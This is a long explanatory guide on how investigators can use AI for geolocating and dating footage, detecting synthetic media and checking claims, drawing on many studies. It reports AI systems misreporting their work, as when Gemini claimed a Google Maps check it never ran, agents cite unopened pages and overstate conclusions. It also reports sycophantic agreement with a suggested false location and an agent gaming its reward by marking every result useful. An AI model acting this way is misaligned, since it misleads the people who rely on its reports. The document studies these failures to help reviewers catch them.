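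Guessing well and explaining well turned out to be partly separate skills. GPT-4.1 had the best explanations but named the right country only 77.8% of the time, less often than any of the other commercial models. All of them date from 2025, and newer ones probably explain themselves better. The kinds of error are still worth knowing, because an investigator who reads the explanation can look for them:

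- **A clue that fits several countries.** Gemini 2.5 Pro called a roadside post "the standard design" for Germany. The road was in Czechia.
- **A clue that isn't in the picture.** Models described road signs that didn't exist, and labelled buildings as particular industrial complexes in other countries.
- **A check that never happened.** Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote that a Google Maps search had confirmed a village in Ukraine. It had no access to Google Maps or any other tool.
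- **A clue that fits almost anywhere,** such as a blue sky or a well-maintained road.

The Ukrainian case is the most instructive because the AI named the right country, so someone who checked only the final answer would have had no reason to doubt the claim about Google Maps. This is a warning for anyone who hopes to supervise AI by reading its explanations. The Paper found the same problem about a year later, when ChatGPT wrote after the test that it hadn't actually matched the terrain in Google Earth.

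Models also miss small details. The experts noticed snow poles in the distance, and yellow and black stripes on the ends of a bridge, which pointed to Panama. Talreja and colleagues suspect that models lose such details when they compress the image. An investigator can get around this by cropping the picture and asking about each part separately.

### Agents with search engines and maps

An AI agent can do some of this itself. In *REVERSE*, Li, Jia and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to repeatedly zoom in on part of the picture, run a reverse image search on that part or a text search on an idea, and mark which results are real evidence. They describe how such agents may crop the wrong part of the picture and follow misleading results, or find the right place among the results but choose a lookalike.

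Li and colleagues explain that an agent trained to judge evidence soon learns to mark every search result as useful if the reward is ordinary accuracy or F1, so they used a measure that gives zero for doing that. Their model placed 48.3% of the photos in one standard collection within 25 km of the correct location, but only 27.5% in a collection with more everyday scenes and fewer landmarks. A photo of a residential street after an attack is more like those in the second collection.

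Searching doesn't reliably help stronger models either. Mao and colleagues gave 13 models web search and found that seven improved on the championship rounds, but only four improved on the locations the researchers had chosen. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 nearly doubled its championship score because it stopped giving up. Gemini 3.5 Flash used up its steps on searching and scored zero in all 42 rounds. A higher step limit might have fixed that, but it wouldn't fix a problem described in The Paper, that once an agent has picked the wrong place, further searches tend to collect material supporting that choice.

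Several designs try to counter this. *SpotAgent* (2026) instructs its model to state what it has seen and what is still missing before it uses a tool. *Thinking with Map* (2026) describes several agents that work with search engines and maps, plus a verifier that receives the picture and all their answers. Geo-Sleuth, an open-source tool in The Paper's test, uses the sun, shadows, skyline and roads to work out where the camera could have been, while also comparing the picture with satellite and street-level images. Its report gives coordinates, an error radius, a confidence rating and the matching images. ChatGPT was slightly more accurate, with a median error of 0.39 km against 0.63 km, but a reviewer can check Geo-Sleuth's answer faster because the matching images are in the report.

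Searching by picture can locate a photo more accurately than searching by a name shown in it. In *OSINT Field Notes #14*, the open-source investigator Benjamin Strick (2026) describes photographing a coffee window in Kyiv with the café's name on the sign. He reports that typing the name into Google Maps led to a different branch near the Chornobyl Museum, while ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all correctly placed the photo on Andriivskyi Descent, in another part of the city. Strick already knew the location because he had taken the photo. An investigator who didn't know it would have had to compare the shopfronts to decide between the Maps result and the chatbots' answer.

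An agent that searches the web may also find the posts that the team is trying to verify. If thousands of people have shared the forty-second video as an attack on a particular town, a search will return that town's name many times. This is a new form of circular reporting, so it makes sense to leave the caption out of the question and to check what the agent's sources contain besides the repeated caption.

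### Less-photographed places, and people in the frame

Models do worse in places that appear less often in their training data. *Where Do Images Come From?* (2026) analyses the captions in large collections of training images and finds that a country's number of images closely follows the size of its economy (a correlation of 0.82). African countries appear in only 3.8% of captions and South American ones in 1.8%. In *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models* (2026), every model tested had its lowest errors in Europe. However, only 1.1% of the test images were African, so the tests share some of the training data's imbalance.

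One result is that models tend to guess famous places. In an example from Anthropic, a photo showed a "Stags Head" pub in Cape Town. Mythos 5 identified the location correctly, but a better-known pub of that name in New Zealand misled Opus 5 and Sonnet 5, which guessed Melbourne and Wellington.

Confirming a location can be harder in some of the same countries. Mao and colleagues note that Street View images are scarce or absent in mainland China and much of Russia and Africa. An investigator checking a location there has to rely on satellite images, which show the layout of roofs and roads but not signs or shopfronts, and on whatever residents have posted.

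The people in a picture can also mislead a model. *GeoBiaset* (Niccoli, Dani and colleagues, 2026) used an image generator to add a person to each of 329 real photos, varying the person's apparent race, sex and clothing. The background stayed nearly the same, so the true location didn't change, but the share of guesses within 2,500 km of it fell by 16% to 47%, depending on the model. When a specialised geolocation model had originally guessed outside the region associated with the added person's apparent race, its new guess fell inside that region more than 28% of the time.

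Accuracy fell partly because the added person covered some of the scene. To separate this effect from that of the person's appearance, Niccoli and colleagues blacked out the person and covered the same area of the original photo. GeoCLIP, a specialised model, placed 81.9% of the original photos within 2,500 km of the correct location, but only 55.3% with the person added. Blacking out the person raised this to 72.7%, almost the same as for the original photos with the same area covered. Blurring only the face helped less, because clothing and other parts of the body also influenced the guess.

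The study covered specialised models and fairly small open ones, so the best commercial chatbots may be less easily misled. An investigator can easily avoid the problem by blacking out the people before uploading a picture. In the Temboro video, which a post on X placed in London, the women's niqabs were the most eye-catching detail but poor evidence of the country. Blacking people out also keeps their faces from the company that runs the model. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* (2026) lists data leakage among the risks of AI geolocation.

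These biases matter most when nobody checks each result. Suppose a human rights group has AI sort 50,000 videos by country and then examines only those labelled Sudan. If the AI labels a Sudanese video as Egypt, the group will never see it. When most of the videos come from countries the AI knows well, a random audit of the whole archive could show a low error rate even if the AI mislabels many Sudanese videos. The group should instead audit a sample of the videos labelled as each neighbouring country.

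### Establishing when

Finding when a picture was taken is harder than finding where, for both people and AI. A picture contains plenty of evidence of its location, but often nothing in it would have looked different a week earlier.

The classic way to work out when a picture was taken is to measure the shadows in it. If a three-metre post casts a four-metre shadow on level ground, the sun was about 37 degrees above the horizon, and the direction of the shadow shows which part of the sky it was in. Investigators have to geolocate the picture before they can turn this into a time, because the sun is in different positions over Kyiv and Khartoum at the same moment. According to *GTPred* (2026), automated methods of this kind also need known coordinates, as well as a visible sky.

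Even a perfect measurement of the sun's position fits two dates in every year, one on each side of a solstice. Shadows can prove that a video wasn't filmed at eight o'clock this morning, but they can't distinguish this June from last June. The same limit applies to Shatwell, Dave and colleagues' *GT-Loc* (2025), a system that estimates the hour, month and location together. It predicts time better than earlier methods, including some that were given the true location, but it doesn't estimate the year, which is usually what matters when checking a caption that says "last night".

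Few published figures show how well AI finds a picture's full date. In *NewsRECON*, Tonglet, Gurevych and colleagues (2026) studied news photos for which reverse image search finds nothing. Their system searches an archive of more than 85,000 news articles for events that resemble the picture, then gives the three best articles to a model as evidence. The best combination got the exact date for 4.8% of photos and the exact place for 35.5%. Without the articles, the same model got 3.2% and 32.5%.

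That comparison tested only small open models, so its results are weak evidence of what the best systems can do. Bellingcat's founder, Eliot Higgins, said in a comment quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2025) that models had improved dramatically since 2023 at working out both when and where images were taken. The low score for dates also reflects strict scoring, which counts a guess one day out as wrong, but an investigator needs the same precision when a caption names a day.

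Models may also date pictures by their style. *Seeing Time* (Zhou, Qing and colleagues, 2026) presents a test of whether models rely on shortcuts such as an image's colour instead of what it shows. Anyone can make a new picture look old with a filter, so a date based on colour is not reliable evidence.

Investigators often date a picture by finding the earliest and latest it could have been taken. The first copy found online gives the latest possible date. The newest thing in the picture, such as a finished building, a campaign poster or a crater, gives the earliest. AI can help by listing everything in the picture that might have changed over time, reading the posters and suggesting where to find dated images of the same street. A person then has to look at those images, and if the two dates are three years apart, the investigator should report a three-year range.

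### A procedure

For geolocation, reviewed delegation works well as long as the review goes back to the picture and the map. With the forty-second video, it could go like this:

1. Extract frames that show different directions, and mark every cut. One file can contain clips from several places. In the Temboro case, ChatGPT's coordinates matched a different clip in the compilation.
2. Black out the people and leave out the caption. When WITNESS staff suggested a false location to Gemini, it agreed with them and invented details.
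3. List the fixed features in the frames before looking at any proposal. Someone who already has a street in mind tends to notice the features that fit.
4. Ask two or three models for several candidates each, with the clue behind every one, and tell them that "I don't know" is an acceptable answer. Crop in on small details and ask about those too.
5. Open the satellite and street-level images yourself. A model's statement that it has checked a map doesn't count, and neither does a picture it has generated.
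6. Compare the features one at a time, including their arrangement, and then look for anything that rules the place out.
7. Save the coordinates, the camera's position and direction, the marked-up images and their dates, so that someone else can repeat the match.
8. Work out the date separately, once the place is certain.

The result of the comparison might look like this invented record:

| Feature in the video | At the proposed place | Result |
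|---|---|---|
| Minaret with two balconies, left of the road | Same, in a resident's photo | Fits |
| Road bends right after the third building | Same, on the satellite image | Fits |
| Notch in the hills behind the minaret | Same direction, in a terrain model | Fits |
| Green cross on the second building | No street-level image | Unknown |
| Corner building has four storeys | Three storeys in a photo from 2021 | Conflict |

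How unusual the matches are matters more than how many there are. If five features each occur on one street in ten, independently of one another, all five occur together on only one street in 100,000. But streets built by the same developer often share their walls, windows and lamp posts, so five such matches may fit the whole neighbourhood. A notch in the hills that lines up with a minaret from only one direction is better evidence.

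The investigator can't ignore the fourth storey just because three other details match. Either this is the wrong street or somebody has added a floor since 2021. A later photo showing four storeys would settle the question and help date the video. If a photo from March 2024 still shows three storeys and one from September shows four, the video can't have been filmed before March 2024.

A confirmed place and date don't prove what the caption says happened there. Strick gives the example of two videos of a street, one showing someone with a gun and the other a person on the ground. A building corner visible in both lets an investigator place the two cameras on one plan. But the plan also shows an area that neither camera covered, where a different shooter could have stood.

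## Judging whether a picture, video or recording is authentic

A video can match a real street and still be fake. In June 2025, Iranian state media circulated what looked like CCTV footage of an Israeli strike on Borhan Street. Some fact-checkers matched the buildings to the street and declared the footage genuine. Specialists who ran AI detection tools on it found blurred patches and a blast that seemed to affect motorcycles and pedestrians unnaturally. Nobody disputes that the strike happened, but WITNESS staff, writing for the Reuters Institute, say the question of whether the video is authentic remains unsolved.

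An investigator with the forty-second video therefore has to check separately whether AI made or altered the file, whether it is older than the caption claims, and whether it shows what the caption says. A genuine video from last night could show a gas explosion rather than an attack, and an AI-made video could depict an attack that really took place.

Most misleading pictures are real, although AI gets most of the attention. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) sorted more than 150,000 Community Notes about misleading images and videos on X, using a language model and keyword lists that agreed with human labels about nine times in ten. About 60% of the images and 76% of the videos were authentic but had the wrong caption, while 16% of the images and 13% of the videos were AI-generated. The number of AI-made items is rising, and AI-made images' share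 of the most viral posts was about 1.6 times their overall share.

Investigators have four main tools:

| Tool | What it relies on | What it can help establish |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical detector | Traces that generators leave in pixels or sound | Whether AI made or altered the file |
| Watermark check | A hidden pattern that the generator added | Whether a particular company's AI made or altered it |
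| Provenance record (C2PA) | A signed history attached to the file | Which device or program produced it, and later edits |
| Reverse image search | Earlier copies online | Whether it is old, and sometimes what someone changed |

None of these methods can show whether the caption is true. That still requires establishing where and when the picture was taken and finding other evidence of the event.

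### What detectors catch, and what they flag by mistake

Developers train a statistical detector on genuine and AI-made images until it can tell them apart, often by details too fine for people to see. The detector scores each file and classifies any above a threshold as AI-made. General-purpose models such as Gemini can also assess whether a picture is real, and can use information about the event as well as the pixels.

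The most relevant recent test, *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), evaluated 24 systems on 600 AI-made or AI-edited images that had circulated online and 638 genuine photographs of similar subjects.

| | AI images caught | Genuine photos flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Visual detectors (average of 10) | 28% | 12% |
| AI models specialised in forensics (average of 6) | 39% | 18% |
| General-purpose AI models (average of 8) | 52% | 6% |
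| Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best overall | 60% | 1.6% |

Scores on older tests did not predict these results well. One visual detector averaged 95% on eight other collections but 61% here, on a measure where guessing would score 50%.

The systems had particular trouble with small edits. In one case, someone used AI to remove two parked vehicles from a photograph, then submitted it as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. None of the 24 systems both accepted the original and rejected the edited version. In 17 of the 20 such pairs, most systems accepted both pictures.

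The table gives results for pictures with any surrounding post cropped away. The general-purpose models caught more fakes when they could see the whole post. GPT-5.6 rejected an image of a train because it carried the watermark of Sora, OpenAI's video generator, but accepted the same image after the researchers cropped the watermark out. On 12 posts where cropping removed both a sign of AI generation and the text of the claim, these models' average recall fell by 45 percentage points. An investigator should try both the whole post and the picture alone, and find out what the model based its answer on.

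Files from social media are also hard to judge because platforms and users compress, resize and filter them. *REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) tested detectors on pictures from 42 generators after putting them through up to five such changes in a row. On the hardest set, the best conventional detector without extra training rated an AI image as more suspicious than a genuine photo in only 55% of pairs. Training on the researchers' own collection raised the best result to 75.2%. Even mild processing hurt performance, largely because the detectors began to flag genuine photos. The same could happen with a video that has passed through several messaging apps.

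This is also a reason to doubt the low false-alarm rates in the table. Yu and colleagues chose photographs with a credited photographer or an archive record, and many were probably cleaner than the copies people share. Chrysidis and colleagues took their genuine images from posts on X, and the six systems they tested flagged between 15% and 31% of them. Some of those images may have been mislabeled, and the two studies tested different systems, but the gap between their false-alarm rates is large.

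Detectors also become less effective as generators improve. In the same study, a detector called RINE caught 75% of AI images from early 2023 but only 39% of those from late 2025. *Déjà VAE* (2026) reports that a widely used benchmark overstates how well detectors perform on images from the web.

Commercial AI image detectors vary widely in accuracy. *Leading AI Image Detection Tools Mislead Online Users* (Blachez, Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2026), from NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, tested five of them on 15 genuine photos related to the Iran war. It also tested two edited versions of each photo, one lightly retouched and one in which AI had changed the meaning, for example by adding smoke over a nuclear site. On average, the tools flagged 13% of the genuine photos. Sightengine flagged none of them, but it recognised only five of the 15 images whose meaning had been changed.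 AI or Not caught all 15 of those and flagged only one genuine photo, but it also flagged 87% of the retouched ones.

At least one tool disagreed with the others on 35 of the 45 images. Some of these disagreements are about whether a retouched photo counts as AI-generated. The companies have no agreed definition, so taking a vote among the tools won't resolve those disagreements.

Detectors do better with sound. The New York Times' *These tools say they can spot AI fakes. Do they really work?* (2026) describes more than 1,000 scans with over a dozen tools, seven of which could check audio. The best two identified AI voices and music even after heavy alteration. A few words shouted over explosions would probably be harder to check. Few of the tools could analyse video. Nvidia has since released a detector for newsrooms that scores every frame of a video without needing a watermark, but the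 European Broadcasting Union (EBU, 2026) had mixed results with the demo.

People can't reliably judge whether a picture is authentic by looking at it more closely. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study with 200 genuine images of legal evidence and 1,200 AI-made ones, found that people did only slightly better than a coin flip.

### How a 90% accurate detector can be wrong two times in three

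As with flagged claims, the likelihood that a flagged file is fake depends on how rare fakes are as well as on the detector's accuracy. For example, a batch of 1,000 files might contain 50 synthetic ones, and a detector might correctly classify 90% of the synthetic files and 90% of the authentic ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Genuine | 95 | 855 | 950 |
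| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flagged files are synthetic, so just 32% of the flags are correct. The detector rarely makes a mistake on any one genuine file, but there are 19 times as many genuine files as fakes. In general:

> share of flags that are correct = (p × r) ÷ (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

Here p is the share of files that are synthetic, r is the detector's recall, and f is the share of genuine files it flags. With the rates that Yu and colleagues measured, the same batch would give these results:

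| | Fakes flagged | Genuine files flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average visual detector | 14 | 110 | 11% |
| Average general-purpose model | 26 | 53 | 33% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30 | 15 | 67% |

The average general-purpose model misses nearly half the fakes, but its flags are about as reliable as those of the hypothetical detector that catches 90%, because it raises fewer false alarms. For a team that might accuse someone of faking a picture, a low false-alarm rate matters more than a high detection rate.

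Because the starting share of fakes matters so much, a detector is more useful on a picture that is already suspect for another reason than on everything that comes in.

A result of "real" needs the same caution. Of the 860 files that the hypothetical detector didn't flag, 99.4% are genuine, but so were 95% of the files in the whole batch. At the rates in Yu and colleagues' test, a picture that had an even chance of being fake still has a 29% chance of being fake after Gemini 3.8 Flash judges it real.

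A second detector helps less than it seems to, because the same compression or blur can mislead both. If 5% of files were synthetic and each detector correctly classified 90% of both real and synthetic files, 81% of the files that both flagged would be synthetic, but only if their errors were independent.

### Why "60–70% AI-generated" is hard to use

Fact-checkers in Cazzamatta's study considered detectors unreliable and found results such as "60–70% AI-generated" hard to communicate, according to Fengler. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a report from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy (CITP), describes journalists making the same complaint at a workshop in June 2026. Reporters want to know whether a picture is authentic, so a 70% confidence rating doesn't help them, and they often can't explain where the number came from.

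Readers could easily take "70% AI-generated" to mean that AI made 70% of the picture. Even readers who understand it as a probability may be misled, because that probability depends on what share of the files being checked are synthetic. Suppose a company tests its detector on a collection that is half synthetic, and 70% of the files with a certain score turn out to be synthetic. In a batch where only 5% of files are synthetic, about 11% of the files with that score would be.

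A detector's score can be very high and still be wrong. After rumours spread that Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, had died in an Iranian strike, he posted a video of himself in a café. The detector Hive rated it 96.9% likely to be AI-generated, and people shared that result as proof of his death. Blachez and colleagues report that other images of the café confirmed the video, and that a filter or light edit had apparently blurred the background. Replacing the score with a plain yes or no would make the result easier to report but hide the uncertainty. A detector would be more useful if its results included how often it flags genuine files of the same kind and quality, and if "can't tell" were a possible result.

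### Why a missing watermark proves little

A watermark such as Google's SynthID is a pattern that the AI generator adds to a picture, sound or video. People can't perceive it, but software designed for that watermark can detect it. The pattern is part of the content, so it usually survives resizing, compression and screenshots.

In July 2026, a picture that seemed to show the US senator Mitch McConnell on life support went viral. The fact-checking site Snopes found Google's SynthID watermark in it, according to eWeek's *Google SynthID Helped Expose a Viral McConnell Deepfake*. The watermark was still detectable after people had screenshotted the picture and shared it on several platforms, according to The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* (2026). A few days later, McConnell's office released a genuine photograph. *What It Now Takes to Establish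 a Fact* (Schellmann and Kshirsagar, 2026) reports that some tools found no trace of AI in this photograph and others gave a low probability that AI was involved, but none could prove that it was real.

Cameras don't add SynthID patterns, so finding one is strong evidence that someone used AI. There are many possible reasons for not finding one:

- The picture came from another company's generator, or from one released before its maker adopted watermarks. OpenAI has used SynthID since May 2026, but Gemini can recognise only the marks from Google's own tools.
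- Heavy editing weakened the mark. EBU saw Google's detector miss an AI-made picture after someone photographed it on a screen. Meta uses a different watermark, and its detector missed some of Meta's own images after cropping.
- Someone removed it deliberately with one of the tools that claim to do so.
- The edit was too small to carry a mark.

Suppose half of the 50 synthetic files in the batch of 1,000 come from generators whose marks the team can check, and the marks survive in 80% of those, so the team finds 20. If the software wrongly finds a mark in one genuine file in 10,000, almost every mark it reports is real. But 30 synthetic files remain among the 980 without a mark, so a missing mark lowers the chance that a file is synthetic only from 5% to about 3%.

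New laws may raise the share of fakes with a detectable mark. Rules in the EU and California that took effect in August 2026 require many AI companies to offer a public detector for their own output. That month, WITNESS and Indicator, a publication on digital investigations, examined 13 companies. Seven seemed to have no detector, and only one of the other six had one that recognised all the test images from its own generator.

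A watermark also may not show which part of a picture AI changed. Google's *Verify AI-generated images, videos, and audio* explains that a SynthID mark means Google's AI made or edited "all or part" of the file. For video, Gemini names the segments where it found the mark, but not everything in them is necessarily synthetic. Someone might use AI to brighten a genuine frame from the forty-second video to make the street sign visible. The brightened frame could carry a watermark, and anyone who wanted to deny the attack could cite that watermark. To find out what changed, an investigator has to compare the frame with the original.

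Asking a chatbot to check for a watermark adds another possible source of error. In January 2026, the White House posted a photo of the activist Nekima Levy Armstrong crying during her arrest. The Intercept got conflicting answers about the picture from Gemini: first that SynthID had found signs of Google's AI in it, then that it was authentic, and finally that Google's AI hadn't made it. In July, Schenk (2026) of the fact-checking site Lead Stories reported in *Warning* that Gemini repeated the result for the first file in a chat when users asked about a second one. Google fixed that fault within weeks. It is still sensible to use a company's dedicated detector where there is one, or otherwise to start a new chat for each file, and to save the result.

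### What a signed record shows

C2PA, a standard that technology companies and newsrooms support, documents where a file came from. A camera or program that uses it attaches a record to the file and signs the record cryptographically. Programs used later add their edits to the record and sign those too. If someone changes the file without updating the record, checking the file gives an error.

A valid record is good evidence of which device or software produced the file and what happened to it afterwards. It doesn't show that the caption describes the scene accurately. Schellmann and colleagues give the example of a photo of a missile fragment outside a school. Even if the photo is authentic, somebody still has to establish whose missile it was.

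Most files that reach an investigator have no C2PA record, because social media platforms regularly strip it out. One news organisation that tried to adopt C2PA found that its own software removed the records when photos arrived. The supplier fixed that, but the publishing system still deletes the records before readers see the photos. Some photographers in dangerous places deliberately use cameras without C2PA because the record could help a government track them. Treating a missing record as suspicious would penalise these photographers. An unsupported version or a software fault can also make a record show as invalid, so an invalid record doesn't prove that a file is fake.

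### Earlier copies

Reverse image search is the oldest of the four tools, and it often gives the clearest answer. If the forty-second video was online two years ago, it doesn't show last night's attack, regardless of a detector's result. Anyone can open the old post and compare the two. An early date can also help rule out AI generation, because an identical copy from 2011 predates the generators that could have made it.

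The search can also reveal edits by finding the original picture. In the Levy Armstrong case, the US homeland security secretary had posted the same scene less than an hour before the White House did, and in that version she wasn't crying. Comparing the two was more informative than Gemini's three answers because it showed exactly what had changed. Her lawyer, who had been there, confirmed that she hadn't cried.

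Chatbots are a poor replacement for reverse image search. According to the Reuters Institute article, Grok misidentified photos of National Guard troops in Los Angeles as having been taken in Afghanistan in 2021, although a reverse image search would have led to the newspaper that published them. ChatGPT and Gemini also accepted an AI-generated "CCTV" picture of Times Square as genuine and described its landmarks. They seem to have treated the plausible location as evidence that the picture was real.

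A search that finds no match doesn't prove that a picture is new. Searching for several frames of a video in more than one search engine reduces misses. Finding out who first posted the file also helps, because the account's history may contain other dubious material, as a PolitiFact reporter told Poynter.

### Which findings can stand alone

Princeton CITP's *Newsroom Guide for Authentication and Verification in the AI Age* (2026) recommends treating these tools as parts of a workflow rather than as definitive judges of "real" or "fake". It distinguishes authentication (where a file came from) from verification (whether it shows what people say it shows). Visual investigators give similar advice in Columbia Journalism Review's *The Future of Visual Investigations, If We Can't Trust Our Eyes* (2026). Henk van Ess, who trains investigators and builds tools for them, worries most about photos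 that are 99% real, such as one where someone changed only the badge on a soldier's uniform. He recommends combining detectors with a "detective", because either alone will probably fail.

The test results support that advice, though some findings need much less support than others:

| Finding | What it establishes by itself | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copy, reliably dated before the event | The file doesn't show that event | What it does show |
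| Original of an edited picture | What someone changed, once a person has compared the two | Who changed it, and why |
| Watermark found by the company's own detector | AI made or altered at least part of the file | Which part, and whether the change matters |
| Valid C2PA record | The device or software, and the recorded edits | Whether the caption is true |
| Detector score, high or low | Nothing; it is a lead | Whether AI was involved |
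| No watermark, record or earlier copy | Nothing | All three questions |

Software can run all of these checks unsupervised on every incoming file, as long as it only attaches the results and never labels a file "real" or "fake". A person should confirm any match with an older copy before the team uses it, and confirming a match usually takes a minute or two. A detector score is a reason to look further, but the team shouldn't publish it as evidence.

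Nothing in the table proves that an unsigned file is genuine. Imogen Piper, a visual forensics reporter at the *Washington Post*, told Columbia Journalism Review that she worries more about proving that something is real than about proving that it is synthetic. She values being able to corroborate material with reporters in the field. The team could ask whoever filmed the forty-second video for the original file and anything they recorded just before and after it. Footage of the same smoke, filmed from another street by someone unconnected to the first person, would be better evidence than any detector's score.

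## Searching for evidence and drafting a verdict

An AI agent is a language model that can run searches, open pages and choose its next step. It can now look for that second video of the smoke, along with any hospital statement, official record or news report that supports or contradicts the caption. It can search and draft a verdict in minutes, while the same work can take a person hours. But a two-paragraph draft depends on dozens of small decisions, and a reader can see only some of them.

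### From a claim to a draft

Suppose the caption on the forty-second video adds that the town's hospital treated forty people injured in the attack. An agent would go through roughly these steps:

| Step | What the agent does | How it can fail | Does the draft reveal the failure? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split | Turns the claim into questions, such as how many people the hospital treated | Never asks what caused the injuries | No |
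| Search | Looks for answers to each question | Misses the hospital's own statement | No |
| Read | Picks out the passages that matter | Cites a page that doesn't support the sentence | Yes, if the reviewer opens the link |
| Weigh | Compares the sources | Counts five reports as independent when all five copied one post | Only if the reviewer traces them |
| Draft | Writes a verdict with links | Writes "true" or "false" when the evidence is insufficient | Sometimes |

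Checking a claim often means answering questions that depend on one another. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) uses the invented claim "The founder of Acme was born in France". To check it, a system has to find out that Mira founded Acme, that Mira was born in Alder, and that Alder is in France. The page about Alder shares almost no words with the claim, so a single search for the claim may miss it. An agent can search for the founder first and use the answer in its next query.

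Circular reporting makes it hard to weigh sources correctly. Suppose a news report of forty injured is four times as likely to appear if the figure is right as if it is wrong, and the odds start out even. One report makes the figure 80% likely to be right, and five independent reports make it 99.9% likely. If all five outlets took the number from the same Telegram post, their reports are no more evidence than one, and the figure is still only 80% likely to be right.

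No one seems to have published a measurement of how often agents make this mistake, but they have plenty of opportunities to make it. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about politics, health and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. A detection tool classified about 16% of the sources the four systems cited as AI-generated. An AI-generated page can be accurate, but it probably contains no original reporting.

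### Evidence missed and evidence misjudged

A wrong verdict looks the same whether the agent missed the evidence or found and misjudged it. To tell these errors apart, Pavlíček and colleagues had a small open model check 293 claims twice.

In one round, the model searched small collections of passages that the researchers had chosen using the human annotators' evidence. A single search found everything needed for 226 of the 228 claims that had such evidence. The system still answered "not enough information" for 34 claims that had a clear answer, although the model had the complete evidence for 33 of them. The model declined to decide 15 of those 33. It decided the other 18, but automatic rules meant to catch unsupported verdicts overruled it.

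One claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions to the country's prosperity. The model had a sentence that contradicted this, and its written reasoning concluded that the claim was refuted, but it then entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage supported the claim, a rule changed the verdict to "not enough information". Someone who saw only that label would think the search had failed.

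In the other round, the system had to search about 20 million Wikipedia passages, or a full archive of web pages for each claim, and its accuracy fell by 17 to 29 percentage points. Letting the model plan its questions or choose its own search tools didn't recover the lost accuracy. The best current models would presumably do better, but the size of the drop is still a good reason to check how much material a system had to search when reading any published accuracy figure.

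### Links that don't support the sentence

A linked page may not exist, may be about something else, or may support only a weaker statement. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2025 test in which the linked page supported the sentence for 78% of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% from Claude with search. In a 2026 test based on real users' questions, the best system scored 65% for citation quality. The two tests use different questions and scoring, so the lower score doesn't mean that citations got worse.

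Overstatement is the hardest of these errors to notice because the link can work and the number can match the source. If the hospital wrote that it had treated forty people since Monday, mostly for smoke inhalation, a draft might cite that statement as evidence that the attack injured forty people.

*Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) measured how often this happens in long research reports. An AI judge compared each report's main conclusions with everything the report cited and scored the overstatement from 1 to 5. The table gives the share of conclusions that scored at least 3, which the researchers consider materially misleading. Each range covers four sets of questions.

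| System | Materially overstated conclusions |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with search | 25–27% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with search | 23–32% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with search | 45–54% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with search | 46–60% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 85–93% |

The true rates may be lower, because a human annotator agreed with only 62% of the judge's flags in a sample. Many of the questions also asked for a broad overview or a comparison, and such questions encourage more generalising than a question about one hospital.

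Agents overstate their conclusions partly because they cite pages they haven't opened. On one set of questions, Luna opened 19% of the pages it cited and Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Both worked mostly from short search engine extracts. When the researchers gave both models the full text and told them to match their conclusions to the evidence, Luna's share of overstated conclusions fell from 29% to 12% and Sonnet 5's from 61% to 25%. Either change alone had a much smaller effect. A team that uses an agent should therefore make it open every page it cites and copy the passage it relies on, so that a reviewer can compare the agent's sentence with the passage in seconds.

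A second AI can help find bad citations, but it isn't reliable enough to replace the reviewer. *DeepFact* (2026) presents an agent that checks claims in research reports. The agent judged 83.4% of claims correctly, compared with 69.1% for the best earlier agent.

Automatic scores for citations can be misleading too. One of the 2026 CheckThat! tasks was to write a fact-checking article from a given verdict and sources. Galat and Rizoiu (2026, *UTS at CheckThat! 2026*) came second of 11 teams with a program that copied a sentence from each source into a fixed template. Their score went down when they had a language model write the article instead. The program's citations scored 0.299, against 0.671 for the winner, because a very small AI judge rejected most of them. This probably reflects the judge's weakness more than the quality of the citations, since the program copied the sentences word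 for word.

### Agreement with professional fact-checkers

The largest comparison with professional verdicts is now rather old. *Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models from early 2025 or before on about 6,000 claims that the US site PolitiFact had rated on its six-point scale, from "True" to "Pants on Fire". Standard models without search had macro-F1 scores of roughly 0.1 to 0.3. Reasoning models did only slightly better. Search added 0.50 to GPT-4o's score and 0.35 to GPT-4o mini's, but Google's Gemini models did worse with it.

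Six labels make this a strict test, since two careful editors could disagree over "half true" and "mostly false". Tests with only two labels have a different problem because fact-checkers rarely find a claim to be true. According to *Fact-check?* (2026), only 8.0% of about 118,000 claims checked by 39 organisations were rated true, so a program that always answered "not true" would be right about the other 92%.

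It is worth asking for an AI tool's accuracy on true claims separately, because overall accuracy can hide a weakness there. In *No Hindsight for LLM Fact-Checkers*, Lu and Setiawan (2026) asked Qwen3-14B, a mid-sized open model, to judge 2,554 claims from memory. It was right 71.0% of the time, only slightly better than the 67.9% it would have scored by answering "false" to everything, and it recognised only 42% of the true claims. An agent with that weakness would score respectably on a fact-checker's archive of mostly false claims but would call many accurate captions false.

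### When the answer is already online

Search helped OpenAI's models partly because PolitiFact's verdicts are on the web. Between 44% and 46% of their answers, or about 70% of those with any link, linked to PolitiFact's own article on the claim. When a system finds the published fact-check, which researchers call leakage, it has matched the claim without investigating it.

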